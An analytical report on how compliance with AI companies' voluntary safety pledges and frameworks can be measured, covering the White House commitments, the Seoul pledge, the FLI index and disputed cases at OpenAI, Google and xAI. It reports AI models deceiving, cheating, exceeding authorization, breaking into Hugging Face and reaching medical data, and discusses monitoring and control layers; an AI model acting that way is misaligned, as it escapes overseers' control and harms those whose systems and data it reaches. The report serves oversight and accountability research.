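A framework's wording shows what a company would have to do to comply, but not whether the company does it. Researchers can test compliance most easily with pledges, because many companies sign the same text and can be assessed with the same questions. Such studies measure demonstrated fulfilment, which means public evidence that a company kept a promise, so they can miss promises that were kept without public evidence.

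In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models (have people try to make them misbehave), share information about risks, protect model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on their models, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change. The government set up no procedure for checking whether the companies kept these commitments.

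### From eight commitments to 30 indicators

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies. The commitments were too loose to score as written, so the researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledge's own words. For example, one commitment included a general promise to empower trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children, which became four indicators.

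They then wrote a criterion for each indicator. To pass the one on trust and safety teams, for example, a company's documents had to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection AI passed.

The evidence came only from the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024, such as technical reports, system cards, blog posts and usage policies. The researchers searched these by hand and used an AI search engine to find more. They excluded press reports and leaks, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

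Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The two researchers initially agreed on 363 pairs (75.6%), which Wang and colleagues call substantial. But about half of the final answers were yes, and two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time, so the initial rate was only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

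### Who scored well

The average score was 53%, or 256 passes out of 480. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. Every company described its models' capabilities, which companies have a commercial reason to do anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received a pass for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

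The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. These are nearly the same finding, because the July signatories were the six Forum members plus Inflection, which scored 37%.

Forum membership also earned points directly, because the scorers accepted it as evidence for two indicators on sharing information. This explains about 5 points of the 34-point gap between members and non-members. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fit the commitments better. If so, the pledge may have changed their conduct very little.

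Eight companies made no models that produce sound or images, so the scorers automatically passed them on all four indicators about marking such content. Palantir, one of the eight, sells data-analysis software. It also got three automatic passes on weight security because the researchers did not regard it as a frontier developer, so seven of its 14 passes were automatic. If these 35 company-indicator scores were left out of the calculation entirely, the overall average would be about 50%.

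### The weight-security figure

Protecting model weights had the lowest average score of any commitment, 17%. Each of the 16 companies was judged on three indicators, making 48 judgments. Eight of these were passes, earned by five companies.

| Company | Keeps weights in a secure environment | Has a program to detect insider threats | Limits access to staff who need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
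| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Google | No | No | Yes |
| The other eleven | No | No | No |

The paper also gives a figure of 23%, which includes Palantir's three automatic passes. The two figures differ in how they treat a promise that doesn't apply to a company. Counting it as a failure makes the industry look careless, while counting it as a success gives the company credit for guarding something it does not have. Leaving Palantir out would give eight passes out of 45, or 18%.

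Eight passes are also too few to rank companies by. Anthropic could have received full marks with one clearer sentence. It failed the access indicator because its framework described tools for managing access without specifying that they restricted access to the weights.

### What a zero means

A zero in this study means the researchers found no public document good enough to earn a pass. The company may have broken its promise or kept it privately, or the promise may never have applied to it.

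Suppose Larkfield, an invented company, promises an association of hospitals that it will encrypt patients' messages and publish its miss rate every January. If Larkfield hasn't published the rate by February, any hospital can see that it broke that promise. But the hospitals learn very little if its website doesn't mention encryption, because a company that does encrypt messages might not mention it either.

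A company has reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights, and the 2023 pledge didn't require it to. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required publication. But Wang and colleagues point out that for each weight-security indicator, at least one company passed, so the others could probably disclose something without helping thieves.

A company's silence about a practice is much stronger evidence that it doesn't follow the practice when the practice can't work in secret. For example, a company that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws has to tell at least some of them about the rewards. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on both indicators for such rewards, and few of them are likely to have been running a generous program in secret.

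Of the gaps in companies' disclosures, a missing public report comes closest to a breach, because companies promised the report itself. Eleven companies failed the indicator on publishing safety evaluations, but the reasons matter. Nvidia, for example, had published safety results for its flagship model but none on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. For the companies that signed in July 2023, the promise covered only models more powerful than those already released, such as GPT-4, so a company that never built one could publish nothing without breaking its promise.

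Other zero scores come from promises that suited only some signatories. Meta, for instance, publishes the weights of its Llama models, so a thief gains nothing by stealing them after release, although the pledge still covered them before release. The study recommends tailoring commitments to individual companies or their roles in the industry.

Passing scores also need careful interpretation. Meta received a pass for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child exploitation. All 16 companies received a pass for joining an information-sharing forum because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.

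Asking companies directly has some of the same problems. Wang and colleagues compare their results with those of Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review, who contacted the first seven signatories a year after they signed and received six replies. She found more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information, outside reporting of flaws and public reports.

### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

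Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. This makes the commitments easier to check in one respect, because outsiders can look up whether and when each company published a framework.

The 16 original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Ten of them are among the twelve developers whose frameworks METR and SaferAI compared. The other two, Magic and NVIDIA, were not original signatories. xAI met the deadline with only a draft and published its finished framework in August 2025.

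The six signatories missing from both comparisons are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Z.ai. Their absence is good evidence of a broken promise, unless a company published something that METR and SaferAI did not count. More than a year after the deadline, Z.ai still had no published framework, according to the Future of Life Institute, whose evidence runs to June 2026. The institute also urges Mistral to publish a full framework. Its index doesn't cover the other four companies.

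The index also lists DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud as having no published framework. Unlike Z.ai, neither company was an original Seoul signatory, so neither broke a Seoul commitment by not publishing one.

Publishing on time fulfils only part of the pledge. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. It is harder to say whether these changes break the Seoul pledge, because companies can move the thresholds they set.

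### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its AI Safety Index about twice a year. The summer 2026 edition, the fourth, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preventing AI from causing a catastrophe for humanity), governance, and information sharing. Staff collect public documents and send the companies a survey. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then give each company a letter grade in each area, each deciding how to weight the indicators. The institute averages the grades and keeps each expert's grades confidential.

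| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score in 2026 (A+ is 4.3) | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

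The letter grades exaggerate some differences and hide others. A C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI lost its C+ by falling 0.02 points short, while Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points. Comparisons between editions are also rough, because the institute added two indicators in 2026, on major safety incidents and on military use of AI.

The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest scores, though Z.ai, which answered, scored only 0.01 points higher than Alibaba Cloud, which did not. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, but answering also lets a company supply unpublished evidence, for example on how it protects whistleblowers. A low grade for a company that did not answer could therefore reflect bad practice or missing information, as could a zero from Wang and colleagues.

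The index also measures more than whether companies keep their promises. Of the ten indicators for information sharing, three concern voluntary schemes set up by governments: the Seoul commitments, reporting to the G7, and a European Union code of practice for general-purpose AI. Two others cover whether the company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized. A company could keep every pledge it had made and still lose points on these indicators.

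Grades for existential safety depend even more on the reviewers' views. The best grade is a D+, for Anthropic and OpenAI, and the lowest six companies all got an F. The reviewers criticize Mistral's leaders for consistently playing down the risks of frontier AI. Someone who agrees with Mistral's leaders could attribute its F here to a disagreement about which dangers are real. Mistral can't defend its missing Seoul framework the same way, because it promised to write one.

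Wang and colleagues published a reason for every score, so a company can dispute a single zero, but their yes-or-no scoring gives a token effort the same score as an excellent one. The index's reviewers can distinguish between the two, but because the weights are undisclosed and the grades are averaged, an outsider can't work out exactly why a company got a C rather than a C+.

### Reporting to the G7

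In 2023, the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, with 11 commitments on subjects such as risk management and transparency. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has run a reporting system for the code since 2025. Organizations that choose to take part answer a standard set of questions about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers.

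Standard questions would fix one weakness of the 2023 commitments, because researchers would no longer have to guess whether a company's silence means it has nothing to report. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after making a pledge, on what they did to meet each part of it. They praise Anthropic for keeping a web page that lists its commitments beside its actions.

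The answers are still the companies' own accounts. If Larkfield filled in such a questionnaire, its demonstrated fulfilment would rise even if its work had not changed. A questionnaire about a company's current practices also may not show what it would have done without the pledge. To find that out, a researcher would need to know its practices before the pledge, which is why the study also asks companies what they changed.

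### The White House accord of September 2026

The current US administration has set up two voluntary arrangements. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes an order under which companies can give national security agencies early access to their models that are most capable of hacking. The order does not let the government block a release. This arrangement is the unpublished framework that the White House finalized in August.

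The other arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
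2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees this work and receives reports from those running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

The accord's signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Both had signed the 2023 commitments and the Seoul pledge. According to Stan, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly proposed and drafted the accord, which would mean that a company it covers helped choose its terms.

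Most of the accord is easier to test than the 2023 commitments, because it is clear whether a company has an external auditor but not exactly when it has "advanced privacy". The second layer also calls for OpenAI and Meta to have the internal audits that SaferAI found missing from their published frameworks. Anthropic had already committed to outside audits, so the third layer may add little for that company.

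The promise to keep models from hacking is also unusually strict. If a signatory's model broke into an outside system after September 29, the break-in would be direct evidence that the company's controls had failed, so researchers would not have to interpret the company's silence.

The accord is weaker on enforcement. The White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood they had to police themselves. He suggested a committee of about ten people to watch over the effort and planned to name someone to oversee the agreement (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the same day that how to address the risks was "still under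 discussion". The text leaves open turning the four steps into law, which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads as keeping a tougher federal regime available.

The accord also leaves the problem of evidence mostly unsolved. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and the published accounts of the terms mention no duty to release the findings. Outsiders could confirm that a company had hired an auditor and formed a committee, so a scorer using the 2025 method would record two passes even if the auditor had told the board that the controls were failing.

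## Cases in which a company's conduct was compared with its own framework

Wang and colleagues could score 16 companies against the White House commitments because all 16 had promised the same things. A company's own framework applies only to that company, so critics usually check compliance with it one decision at a time, most often when the company releases a new model.

Such a decision is easier to judge if we know what the framework required, what the company did, what it said in its defense, and who could decide whether it had complied. The safety officer at Larkfield, the invented company, signed a release that had failed the company's own test, and the excuse could have been that a large hospital was waiting. Nobody outside Larkfield had the authority to rule on that excuse. Frontier developers are often in the same position, because they write their frameworks, interpret them and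 judge their own conduct.

Many of the public cases come from the Midas Project, a watchdog group whose Watchtower dashboard tracks changes to companies' AI safety policies and apparent violations of them. Model Republic, which publishes the group's findings, sorts the companies in recent cases into those that evaded their rules (OpenAI and Google), ignored them (xAI) and changed them (Anthropic). For OpenAI and xAI, anyone can check the group's account against the frameworks and system cards. The evidence in the Google case comes mostly from the group's exchange with a spokesperson.

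### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but decided it could not rule this out because the model passed the company's warning thresholds on all three of its hacking evaluations. The model also completed 80% of the attack scenarios in simulated networks, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

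If a model is rated High in cybersecurity, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to tighten its security, contribute to better cyberdefense, and have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", meaning heavy use by its own staff. The framework's reason for this last requirement is that a model that is good at hacking might get around the monitoring and isolation its developer relies on.

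OpenAI did a lot to prevent misuse, but less to prevent misalignment. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, tracked suspicious accounts and made some frequent users verify their identity. For misalignment, an automated system had been reviewing internal use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact. OpenAI wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, the document in which its staff must show that safeguards work.

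OpenAI argued that the rule did not apply. In a note in the system card, it called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cybersecurity ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy.

The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's column describing the risk. The next column lists the required safeguards and has no such condition. As published, the rule covers any model rated High in cybersecurity, though OpenAI may well have had autonomous models in mind when it wrote the rule.

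Another passage also supports the critics' reading. The framework suggests several claims that OpenAI could use to show that it is protected against a misaligned model, including that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. There would be little need for that claim if the rule never applied to non-autonomous models. Under the critics' reading, OpenAI could have written the report and argued in it that the model lacked autonomy. A third passage, the entry on long-range autonomy, is harder to interpret. It requires a misalignment report if a model is High in any category, which could mean every High model or only the autonomous ones.

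OpenAI also used two standards of proof. In cybersecurity, it treated the model as High because it could not rule that level out. In autonomy, it relied on a lack of evidence, although it acknowledged having no robust test and using substitutes. The two abilities overlap. OpenAI could not rule out that the model could automate entire hacking operations, and the framework's example of long-range autonomy is a cyberattack that no human directs.

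The test results in the system card are mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance suggested improved long-horizon autonomy, and US government testers found that it was still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in a test by the security company Irregular that requires planning attacks in several stages. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model rarely deceived its users covertly but was much better at sabotage than earlier models.

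OpenAI's leaders were responsible for the decision, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. Outside the company, only California's attorney general had any authority, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project alleged a violation, that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

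Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode both rejected OpenAI's interpretation. The Midas Project added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. That criticism is fair, because OpenAI published its interpretation the same day as the release that depended on it, so nobody could object beforehand.

The critics' reading of the text is the better one, but winning the argument would have gained them little, because even a company that accepted the rule would have had wide freedom in meeting it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that for misalignment, too, the High standard requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

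The dispute returned in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation. Nolan reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean...* (2026) that the models had worked independently for days, which led some experts to ask whether they had reached the Critical level. Those days of independent work also removed OpenAI's earlier defense, since a model that hacks for days without direction appears to have long-range autonomy. Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. OpenAI replied that it was conducting a review and would publish a technical report.

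In August, OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring had not covered every training run and every use of models with tools. It had concentrated on internal deployments of its frontier models and on its most advanced training runs, where it considered the risks highest. The disclosure still does not establish a breach, because the framework doesn't say whether a hacking evaluation counts as large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI had promised in February to make the wording clearer in future versions, and in August it was still planning a revision.

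### Google's update to Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google's framework calls for evaluations after a material increase in performance. The Deep Think update of February 2026 more than doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on a reasoning test. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied. When the Midas Project asked again, a spokesperson added that the company had run "additional safety evaluations" and that these supported the decision to launch.

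Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week after the Deep Think update, with its own model card. Model Republic infers that the updated Deep Think was probably already running on the new model. If so, the public used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

The inference is plausible, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Developers can also raise a model's scores by letting it work longer on each problem, without changing the model. Even if Google did this, that would not settle whether it complied, because the framework's trigger is an increase in performance, whatever the cause.

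Google's second answer could matter more than its first, because the commitment quoted by Model Republic is to evaluate and doesn't mention publication. The phrase "safety evaluations" could mean tests for the dangers listed in Google's framework or routine checks for offensive or illegal content. Google may have complied and kept the results private if the additional evaluations covered those dangers, but it probably did not comply if they were routine checks.

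Only Google could decide which evaluations the update needed, and the Future of Life Institute could not identify a body at the company with the power to overrule its executives.

A company bound by OpenAI's framework could not rely only on the same defense, that the underlying model had not changed. The framework covers incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in ability, as well as significant changes in how a company deploys an existing model.

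### xAI's limit on dishonesty

The clearest case concerns a numeric threshold for deployment. xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, dated August 20, 2025, set the company's criterion for deploying a system as a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK. MASK compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. A model counts as dishonest on a question if it has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

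Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. The card doesn't mention the limit. xAI wrote that the result did not "currently pose serious concerns" because it had designed the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. The company suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, which teaches the model to answer every request that doesn't show clear intent to do something prohibited.

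This defense has some merit. xAI ran the test without the coding software that normally surrounds the model, so the score may be a poor measure of how the model behaves in normal use. But the framework makes no exception for coding models, and xAI says in its own model card that people can use Grok Code Fast 1 as a general chat model, which is why it ran most of the same tests as it had for its main model, Grok 4. Model Republic also argues that loss of control is a greater danger with a model that acts on its own than with a chatbot.

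xAI had a better defense available that the card doesn't use. The framework's final section allows that, for some types of release, the expected benefits may outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies. xAI's example is a model with hacking skills that it releases to trusted defenders. A generous reader could stretch this clause to cover a coding model. But a company that wants to use an exception should say so and explain the benefits, and a limit that the company can set aside silently gives the public no assurance.

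The framework says only that xAI designates "risk owners" and lets employees report violations anonymously. No outside body could rule on the release, because California's SB 53 did not take effect until January 2026. The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* publicized the case and credited the discovery to AI Lab Watch, a watchdog run by Zach Stein-Perlman. xAI has since replaced the framework with its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated December 31, which states that it complies with SB 53.

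It is less clear whether xAI's breach made anyone less safe. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique published on LessWrong soon after the framework appeared, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. If that is right, a model could stay well under the MASK limit and still be dangerous.

Later xAI models scored close to the limit. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalog page for one of them, gives a dishonesty rate of 47% when the model reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't. xAI's August framework doesn't specify which mode counts, so the same model could pass or fail depending on which one the company chose. Model Republic reports a rate of 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking and describes it as just below the limit. These scores aren't enough to determine whether the limit pushed xAI to make its models more honest, or only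 honest enough to pass in one mode.

xAI's framework had one other numerical condition for release: a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on an internal benchmark. The Grok Code Fast 1 card gives no result for that benchmark. It does report that the model answered none of the harmful requests in xAI's general refusal test, which includes requests about biological and chemical weapons. Outsiders caught the MASK breach only because xAI published both the limit and the score.

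### Lapses that companies report themselves

When Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the policy and listed places where it had fallen short. It had completed one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about how to record changes to its planned tests. It also noted that the model might have performed slightly better on some tests if staff had used standard techniques, such as letting it reason step by step.

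Anthropic said that these lapses posed minimal risk, that staff had used the three extra days to improve the evaluations, and that the model was still well below the policy's thresholds. Only Anthropic assessed whether these claims were true.

An outsider would almost never discover a three-day delay, so a company's own reports can reveal lapses that watchdogs would miss. They also suggest that somebody inside the company was checking its conduct against the framework. But the company chooses which lapses to disclose, and small ones are easier to admit. If it reports only minor lapses, it may have had no serious ones, or it may have left them out.

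OpenAI's 2026 disclosures are less clear-cut. It admitted in the GPT-5.3-Codex card that its internal monitoring fell short of what a Safeguards Report would need, and in August that the monitoring had gaps, but it presented neither as a breach of its framework. OpenAI also did not meet an expectation stated in the framework. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it had not done so eleven days after announcing that Astra might be Critical. Although an expectation is weaker than a promise, readers had reason to believe that clearer rules for Critical models would come before the models themselves.

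Neither OpenAI nor xAI firmly promises to publish the breaches it finds. OpenAI says in its framework that it will investigate reported violations and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action". In its August 2025 framework, xAI lists regular reviews of its compliance among the things it "may" make public.

### Did the framework hold the company back?

A framework constrains a company if it leads the company to do something burdensome that it would not otherwise have done. Nobody can observe what the company would have done without the framework, but outsiders can check whether the framework described the situation in advance, whether the company did what the text required, and whether some other pressure could have produced the same result.

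When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the stronger safeguards that its policy reserved for models that could significantly help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model had reached the threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule this out. The policy had set out both the danger and the response beforehand, and no public accident had forced the company to act.

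Anthropic had prepared the safeguards in time, so they did not stop the release. Some of them also served its commercial interests, since controls that protect model weights from terrorists also protect them from competitors. The case is good evidence that a framework can make a company prepare safeguards, but weaker evidence that it could make one delay a release.

Waiting is much more expensive, and this affects how staff judge test results. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, described the old version as creating "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Model Republic. He doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result, but his account shows how a strict framework could fail without any visible breach. Under that pressure, a company could wrongly conclude that its models were not dangerous,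 and the rules for dangerous models would never apply.

Anthropic's statement of November 2026 is harder to interpret. The company said it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which concerns how much AI speeds up AI development. It based this on expectations about future models, not observations of current ones. The early declaration counts in Anthropic's favor, because a company under pressure to deny dangerous abilities would have had an easy excuse to wait for more evidence.

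Factors other than the policy also influenced the statement. Anthropic made it in a filing for its planned share sale, where misleading investors carries legal risk, and METR had published its own assessment of the acceleration five days earlier. Declaring that a threshold has been met is also easier than acting on it. The declaration would show that the policy constrained Anthropic only if the company then took burdensome steps that the policy required.

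OpenAI's restraint in August 2026 had two causes, which the order of events helps to separate. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, before any finding about Astra, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research systems for work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let this work resume piece by piece under new controls. OpenAI widened its monitoring of Astra and paused some of the work on it only after the August 7 finding that it might be Critical. The incident therefore explains the first restrictions, and the framework probably explains much of what OpenAI added for Astra, though the company was already tightening its security and might have taken the later measures anyway.

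OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company expected a major improvement in handling tasks without human help. On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company said the model did not quite meet its bar for "staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier models.

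OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra was costly. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), Jackson notes that it came just before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. The Preparedness Framework seems to have played a limited part in the decision, because its thresholds measure capabilities and OpenAI withheld the model over how it tended to behave. The framework does require safeguards for a High model to hold up against any tendency to deceive that testers discover, so it could have given OpenAI a reason to refuse release, but it sets no standard for staying within scope.

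The decision fits a newer standard better. OpenAI had written in August that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training, as part of an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The Hugging Face incident helped prompt this change. Later incidents added to the pressure, including one in which OpenAI's agents reached Australian government medical data, and Jackson reports signs that investors were reacting badly to news about model safety.

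Outsiders can't tell how consistently OpenAI applied its standard, because the company had not published it. On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI may have raised its standard after releasing GPT-6 Astra, or GPT-6.1 Astra may have been worse. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but argues that no private company should make it, because a competitor with the same test results could release its model.

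### Four kinds of case

The Midas Project's labels, such as "evading the rules", imply motives that outsiders can rarely establish. It is easier to sort the cases by how a company's conduct relates to the text of its framework.

| Case | Kind | Why |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 (August 2025) | Plain breach | The score was above a published limit, and xAI invoked no exception in the framework |
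| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Disputed reading | OpenAI and its critics disagree about whether the rule applies to models without long-range autonomy |
| Google, Gemini 3 Deep Think (February 2026) | Narrowed scope | Google treated a large improvement as part of a model it had already evaluated |
| Anthropic, late evaluations (disclosed October 2024) | Self-reported lapse | Anthropic identified the departure and published it |

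Some cases could move to another row. xAI's case belongs under plain breach because xAI published a numerical limit for deployment and then deployed a model that did not meet it. xAI tried to narrow the limit's scope by arguing that a coding model raises fewer concerns, and its exception for beneficial releases leaves some room for doubt. Google's case could turn out to be a plain breach, if Deep Think ran on a new model without the evaluations the framework required, or no breach at all.

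The evidence needed to judge whether a company followed its framework depends on the kind of case. The framework and the test result are enough to show a plain breach. When the two sides read the framework differently, someone with authority has to interpret it, and more testing won't help unless they agree on what it requires. When a company has narrowed a rule's scope, the missing evidence is usually technical information held by the company, such as which model was running and what its staff tested.

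Anthropic, the fourth company Model Republic covers, doesn't fit in the table. Model Republic criticizes Anthropic for dropping its pause commitment, which changed the framework but did not violate it.

### Why these cases cannot give a rate of compliance

Suppose Larkfield releases 50 updates in a year, an association of hospitals collects complaints about three of them, and all three broke the testing rule. Larkfield then broke its rule at least three times, but its overall rate is unknown, because the hospitals looked only at releases that seemed suspicious and nobody checked the other 47.

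Watchdogs' lists of AI cases leave out releases in which a company quietly did what its framework required. They also leave out any breach that left no public trace, which could include a lapse in Anthropic's two-person rule for access to model weights. The true rate of compliance could therefore be much higher or much lower than the lists suggest.

Even the number of occasions to count is unclear. GPT-5.3-Codex was one release, but its High rating in cybersecurity brought four requirements, one of which critics disputed, and its High rating in biology brought others. It could be counted as one disputed release or as one dispute among several apparently uncontested requirements. Neither method is wrong, but they give very different percentages.

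Whether a company appears on the list also depends on how much it publishes. xAI is there because it set a numerical limit and then reported a score above it. A company that sets no limit, keeps its scores private or has no framework can't be listed for the same conduct, so the list doesn't rank companies by how careful they are.

The Midas Project concludes from its cases that companies tend to set a safety commitment aside when it would delay a release. The cases show that this happens, but to find out how often, a researcher would also need cases in which a company kept its commitment despite such a conflict. These are much harder to find, because a company may delay a model to finish its safeguards without saying so publicly. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial example of a kept commitment, because the company put safety first, even if its framework was not the main reason.

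To estimate how often companies follow their frameworks, a researcher would have to choose which releases to study before knowing whether the companies had complied. They could take every flagship model that the twelve companies with frameworks released in a year, list what each framework required for each model, and look for evidence on every item. The researcher could check some items in public documents, such as whether a company published its test results, but would need the company's internal records for others, such as who approved access to the weights.

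## When companies rewrite their frameworks

A company that is about to break one of its own rules can change the rule first. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause was not a violation, because the company changed the text before it ever had to keep the promise. A revision, meaning a published change to a framework's text, counts as learning if the company has found that a rule doesn't serve its purpose and replaces it with a better one. It counts as escape if the company changes a rule to avoid a burden the rule is about to impose. The same edit can be made for either reason, and some are made for both.

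### The same edit, a year early and a week early

Suppose two invented developers, Norwell and Castine, have the same rule. Once a model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, the company won't release it until outside testers have spent 200 hours trying to defeat its safeguards. Both cut the requirement to 50 hours. Norwell does this a year before any of its models comes near that capability. Castine does it a week before a release, when its testers have put in 60 hours.

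Castine probably changed its framework to escape a requirement. But its testers may have found every serious flaw within 40 hours in each of four earlier exercises, and the company may have looked at those records only when it had to schedule the fifth. Norwell may have a confidential forecast that its next model will cross the threshold shortly before a planned launch. If so, Norwell is also escaping a requirement, but further in advance.

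To tell the difference, an outsider would need to know when each company started work on the change, what evidence it had then, and whether the old rule would have delayed a particular model. The outsider would also need to see evidence that could justify the lower number, such as the records of four exercises, rather than a general remark about efficiency. Castine could remove most of the suspicion by finishing the 200 hours on its current model and applying the new rule from the next one.

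### Three small revisions at Anthropic

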